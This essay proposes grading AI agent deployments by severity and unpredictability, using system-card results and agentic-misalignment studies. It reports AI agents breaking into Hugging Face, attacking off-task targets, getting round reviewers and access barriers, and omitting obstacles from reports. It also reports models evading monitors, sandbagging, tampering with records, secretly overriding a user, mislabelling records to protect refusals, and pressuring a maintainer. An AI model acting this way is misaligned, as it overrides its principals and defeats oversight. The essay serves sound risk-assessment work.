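The top grade matches OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A safeguard lowers the grade only if it would hold whatever the model did, as a spending limit enforced by a bank would. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't lower the grade, because refusals sometimes fail. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. The model refused 91.5% of them, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model, although OpenAI has further safeguards behind it.

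For unpredictability, an independent tester studies the model in the job for a month and then forecasts what it will do on new tasks. The tester gives three grades:

| Unpredictability | Run-to-run variance: how often a repeated task ends in its most common result | Unforeseen failures: share the tester catches by picking one task in ten to check | Unlisted hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% or more | Over 90% | The software allows only a few actions, and the tester has tried them all |
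| 2 | 95–99% | 50–90% | New kinds of harm are rare, and outside limits keep them small |
| 3 | 80–95% | 20–50% | Testing still turns up new kinds of harm |
| 4 | Below 80% | Under 20% | Nobody can say where the list of possible harms ends |

Picking tasks at random would catch about 10% of the failures, so a 4 in the middle column means the tester is doing little better than guessing.

A regulator who needs a single figure can take the highest of the three grades, because a model that always gives the same answer is still unpredictable if nobody can list what it might do. This treats a 4 for variance as equal to a 4 for unlisted hazards, which is arbitrary, so the regulator should also record all three grades.

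### Severity, from the developers' own ratings

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's ratings of its two newest models from their *system card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. They are higher than the ratings that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | AI that improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
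| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

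OpenAI had fairly direct evidence for giving GPT-6 Astra this rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unreported flaws during the test. Experts also watched it find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

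After only a few days of tests in August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it confirmed the rating less than four weeks later. Because ratings can change this quickly, severity grades should be dated, just as predictability grades should.

OpenAI describes two ways these abilities could lead to severe harm. Criminals could use the model, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The harm might be the same, but the developer has to predict what people will do in the first case and what the model will do in the second. Checking who gets access helps only with the first. OpenAI also has to guard against the second inside the company, before the model has any customers.

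Anthropic and Google do not use OpenAI's levels, and Anthropic's Risk Reports express likelihood in words. A regulator would therefore have to translate each company's findings into one scale of harm before comparing the models.

### A surprise becomes a test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on ExploitGym, a set of cyberattack exercises. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer while it tightened security.

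Its researchers then tested for the same behaviour by adding tempting targets outside the assigned task to the hardest exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, attacked those targets in 55% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The behaviour had become a listed hazard, as key bounce did once somebody noticed it in drug pumps.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on several such tests:

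| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a target outside its assigned exercise | 55% | 0% |
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |

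This is a large improvement, but the result of one test does not predict the results of the others. A tester who had run only the first three might have concluded that Astra respects restrictions, and would not have expected 19% on the fourth. Most situations in that fourth test had low stakes. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on the planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

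The office tests contain another failed forecast. The 8.0% and 3.0% are for agents with instructions about when to ask the user for approval. Without those instructions, Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tasks and Astra in 3.4%. The instructions cut Sol's rate by more than half. Anyone who expected the same proportional benefit for Astra would have forecast

$$3.4\% \times \frac{8.0}{18.8} \approx 1.4\%$$

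The actual rate was about twice that. Astra made fewer unauthorised transactions with the instructions, but its rate of data leaks was 4.5% with them and 4.3% without, a difference that may be noise. OpenAI made these tasks ambiguous on purpose, so both models should do better in an ordinary office.

Astra's good results did not carry over to the next version. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

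OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so it presumably expected better results. Its tests caught the problem in time. Jackson credits the company for that but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. The same objection applies to grades, because if the developer is the only tester, outsiders learn how predictable a model is only when the developer chooses to tell them.

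GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI also had to adjust how the model refuses high-risk requests, because it had become easier to trick. In eleven weeks, the Astra line went from a clear improvement to a version unfit for release, and then to one with a different mix of faults. A predictability grade from early September would have been out of date by the end of the month.

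### The founder's laptop

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six companies into simulated jobs to look for serious misbehaviour. In one simulation, an agent works on the laptop of a startup founder who is closing the company and hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself.

GPT-5.5 behaved very differently across runs of this scenario. In one run it helped the founder mislead the investors and removed the payment from a company file. In another it recognised the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. In a third it helped at first, then found stronger evidence and, after the founder had told it to stop, secretly warned the investors. Lynch and colleagues count the warning as a failure too. The agent could have been wrong about the founder, and it could not have taken the message back.

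Each model went through the scenario 20 times, and GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of its runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 43% to 82%. Under the grading rule, a model whose most common result occurs in 65% of runs would get a 4 for variance.

Another simulation gave the agent a research project that conflicted with its apparent views about the welfare of AI systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, did so secretly once. The other ten models never did, but most of them interfered openly fairly often, in between 2 and 13 of their 20 runs. A clean record over 20 runs is also weak evidence, because a model that secretly interfered 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of one:

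$$0.86^{20} \approx 5\%$$

These rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, sometimes targeting particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody found the version that would make that model fail. Twelve of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs included a remark that the situation might be a test. The models are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra. The case studies are better evidence about which hazards to list than about how likely they are, since a company that had never thought of an agent secretly spoiling an experiment can now test for it.

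Lynch and colleagues mention a similar case outside the laboratory. A volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The harm was small, but few people would have listed such an attack among the risks of automated programming.

### One model in three jobs

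Suppose three companies use GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of the evidence for their grades comes from GPT-6 Astra or older models, so the grades are rough judgements.

A parcel company uses the model to answer customers' questions. The model can look up the logged-in customer's order and refund up to $50, and the payment system stops all refunds once they reach $5,000 in a day. The model cannot run code or use the internet. The worst credible outcome is a few days of refund losses and some bad advice, so severity is 2.

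Variance gets a 2 because GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied on the short questions in Google's test, but real conversations are longer. Unforeseen failures also get a 2, because staff know roughly where to look. When Rabanser and colleagues tested airline agents, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Some customers will also try to cheat. In an outside test of GPT-6 Astra by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5%. OpenAI compares this with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The parcel company cannot foresee which tricks will work, but the payment limit applies to all of them. Unlisted hazards get a 2 rather than a 1 because, although the agent can take only a few actions, it can write anything to a customer.

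An online pharmacy uses the same model to fix faults in its website. The model works offline on a copy of the code, and an engineer reads every change before it goes live. If the engineer missed a security hole, every customer's medical records could leak irreversibly, so severity is 3.

This job has more steps than a customer's question, so variance gets a 3. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks is useful evidence about unforeseen failures. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated processes wider permissions than they needed. An engineer can look for both, but GPT-6.2 Astra more often leaves obstacles out of its reports, which makes it harder to know which changes need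 a second look. Unforeseen failures therefore also get a 3. The isolated copy and the review justify a 2 for unlisted hazards.

Finally, a manufacturer tells the model to spend two weeks making the company's computer systems more secure. It has passwords, internet access and permission to run code, and nobody approves its individual steps. Severity is 4 because OpenAI assesses the model as capable of severe harm and here it also has the access to cause it. OpenAI monitors the model and can stop it when it seems to be doing something unauthorised. This makes a disaster less likely but does not lower the grade, because a monitor can miss things.

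Here the tester would have great trouble picking out the bad steps in advance. If each piece of work had a 3% chance of an unwanted outcome, as in the deliberately tricky office tests, and the job contained 100 independent pieces, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 95\%$$

Even at a tenth of that rate, it would be about 26%. The manufacturer can be fairly sure that something will go wrong but does not know what. Unforeseen failures and unlisted hazards both get a 4. Variance gets a 3, though the simulations on the founder's laptop would support a 4.

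| Job | Severity | Variance | Unforeseen failures | Unlisted hazards | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Supervised coding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Open-ended security work | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the three jobs gets the same grade on both axes, which is evidence against treating the axes as separate. A model with more access has more ways to do harm and can also do more things that nobody foresaw, so the two grades rise together.

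The manufacturer could break this pattern by running the same two-week task on a spare machine that has no network connection and holds only copied data, and then destroying the data. Unpredictability would still be 4, but severity would fall to 1. The disconnection would have to be physical, because a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software might get past a software barrier.

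### What the combination rule changes

The product, the one-step raise and the two gates, with the same thresholds as before, give these results:

| Job | Grades | Product | One-step raise | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | (2,2) | 4 | 2 | Neither |
| Supervised coding | (3,3) | 9 | 4 | Approval and trial |
| Open-ended security work | (4,4) | 16 | 4 | Approval and trial |
| The same work, disconnected | (1,4) | 4 | 2 | Trial |

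None of the rules changes the order of the three original jobs, but the one-step raise puts supervised coding in the same class as two weeks of unsupervised work on a live network. This happens because the scale stops at 4, so the most dangerous job cannot move up. The gates have the same problem until the regulator adds a stricter one, such as a ban on severity 4 without proven containment.

As with the cartoon generator and the refund agent, the product and the raise place the disconnected job and customer service at the same level, and only the gates separate them.

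The choice of rule also decides how much a disagreement matters. Suppose an optimist gives supervised coding a 2 for unpredictability, because the engineer reads everything, and a pessimist gives customer service a 3, because the next version of the model may behave differently:

| Disputed placement | Grades | Product | One-step raise | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding, to an optimist | (3,2) | 6 | 3 | Approval |
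| Customer service, to a pessimist | (2,3) | 6 | 3 | Trial |

The two disputed placements get the same result under either the product or the raise. Under the gates, the optimist and the pessimist would at least be arguing about a particular precaution.

### Predictable enough, if the limits hold

The optimist has a good case for bounded jobs. The parcel company does not need to foresee every reply. It needs to know that total losses will stay below a certain amount, much as a casino does. If the model handles 1,000 conversations a day and independently makes a mistake in 2% of them, the company should expect about 20 mistakes a day, with a standard deviation of

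$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} \approx 4.4$$

It can budget for that, and the payment limit covers the days when the estimate is wrong.

The record of incidents partly supports this view. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing attack exercises, not serving customers, and OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Testing also stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it. Most measured kinds of misbehaviour became much rarer from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

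The pessimist would reply that those measurements are becoming less informative. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, at least in some tests. GPT-6 Astra could already deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when researchers told it to. Mowshowitz argues that if a model recognises tests more often and its scores only stay level, the developer is losing ground. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody knows how the model would have scored if it hadn't recognised the tests. The problem matters less for the parcel company, whose limits work even if every test was misleading.

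Mistakes also may not be independent, since an update to the model could make many conversations go wrong on the same day. The parcel company would lose at most $5,000 in refunds, but many customers would also get bad advice.

A model given a narrow task may still act on considerations outside it. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade 18 records by answering only whether another AI had complied with its operator's instructions. The AI had refused in every record, so the right answer was always "no". When the prompt said that developers would use records marked "no" to discourage similar refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. When the prompt said they would use records marked "yes" instead, the error rate fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the two rates were 74% and 3%.

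A choice between two labels is about as tightly bounded as an output can be. Yet a company that tested its grader with one sentence and later changed the sentence could have been badly surprised. Models from other developers made far fewer of these mistakes, with GPT-5.5 at 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1%, but the comparison isn't fair because all the records involved a Claude model refusing on moral grounds.

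When the instructions defined compliance more strictly, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label much less often, in only 7% of cases. In another 76% it gave no usable label, mostly because it declined to answer. A company can detect missing labels and pass those records to a person, but it can't readily detect wrong labels because they look like right ones.

The optimist therefore has the stronger case for customer service, where the payment system enforces the limit without relying on the model. For supervised coding, the grade depends on how the engineer checks the work. An engineer who runs separate tests and reads every line isn't relying on the model either, which might justify a 2. The grade should stay at 3 if the engineer mostly reads the model's own summary, because the model's reports have become less complete.
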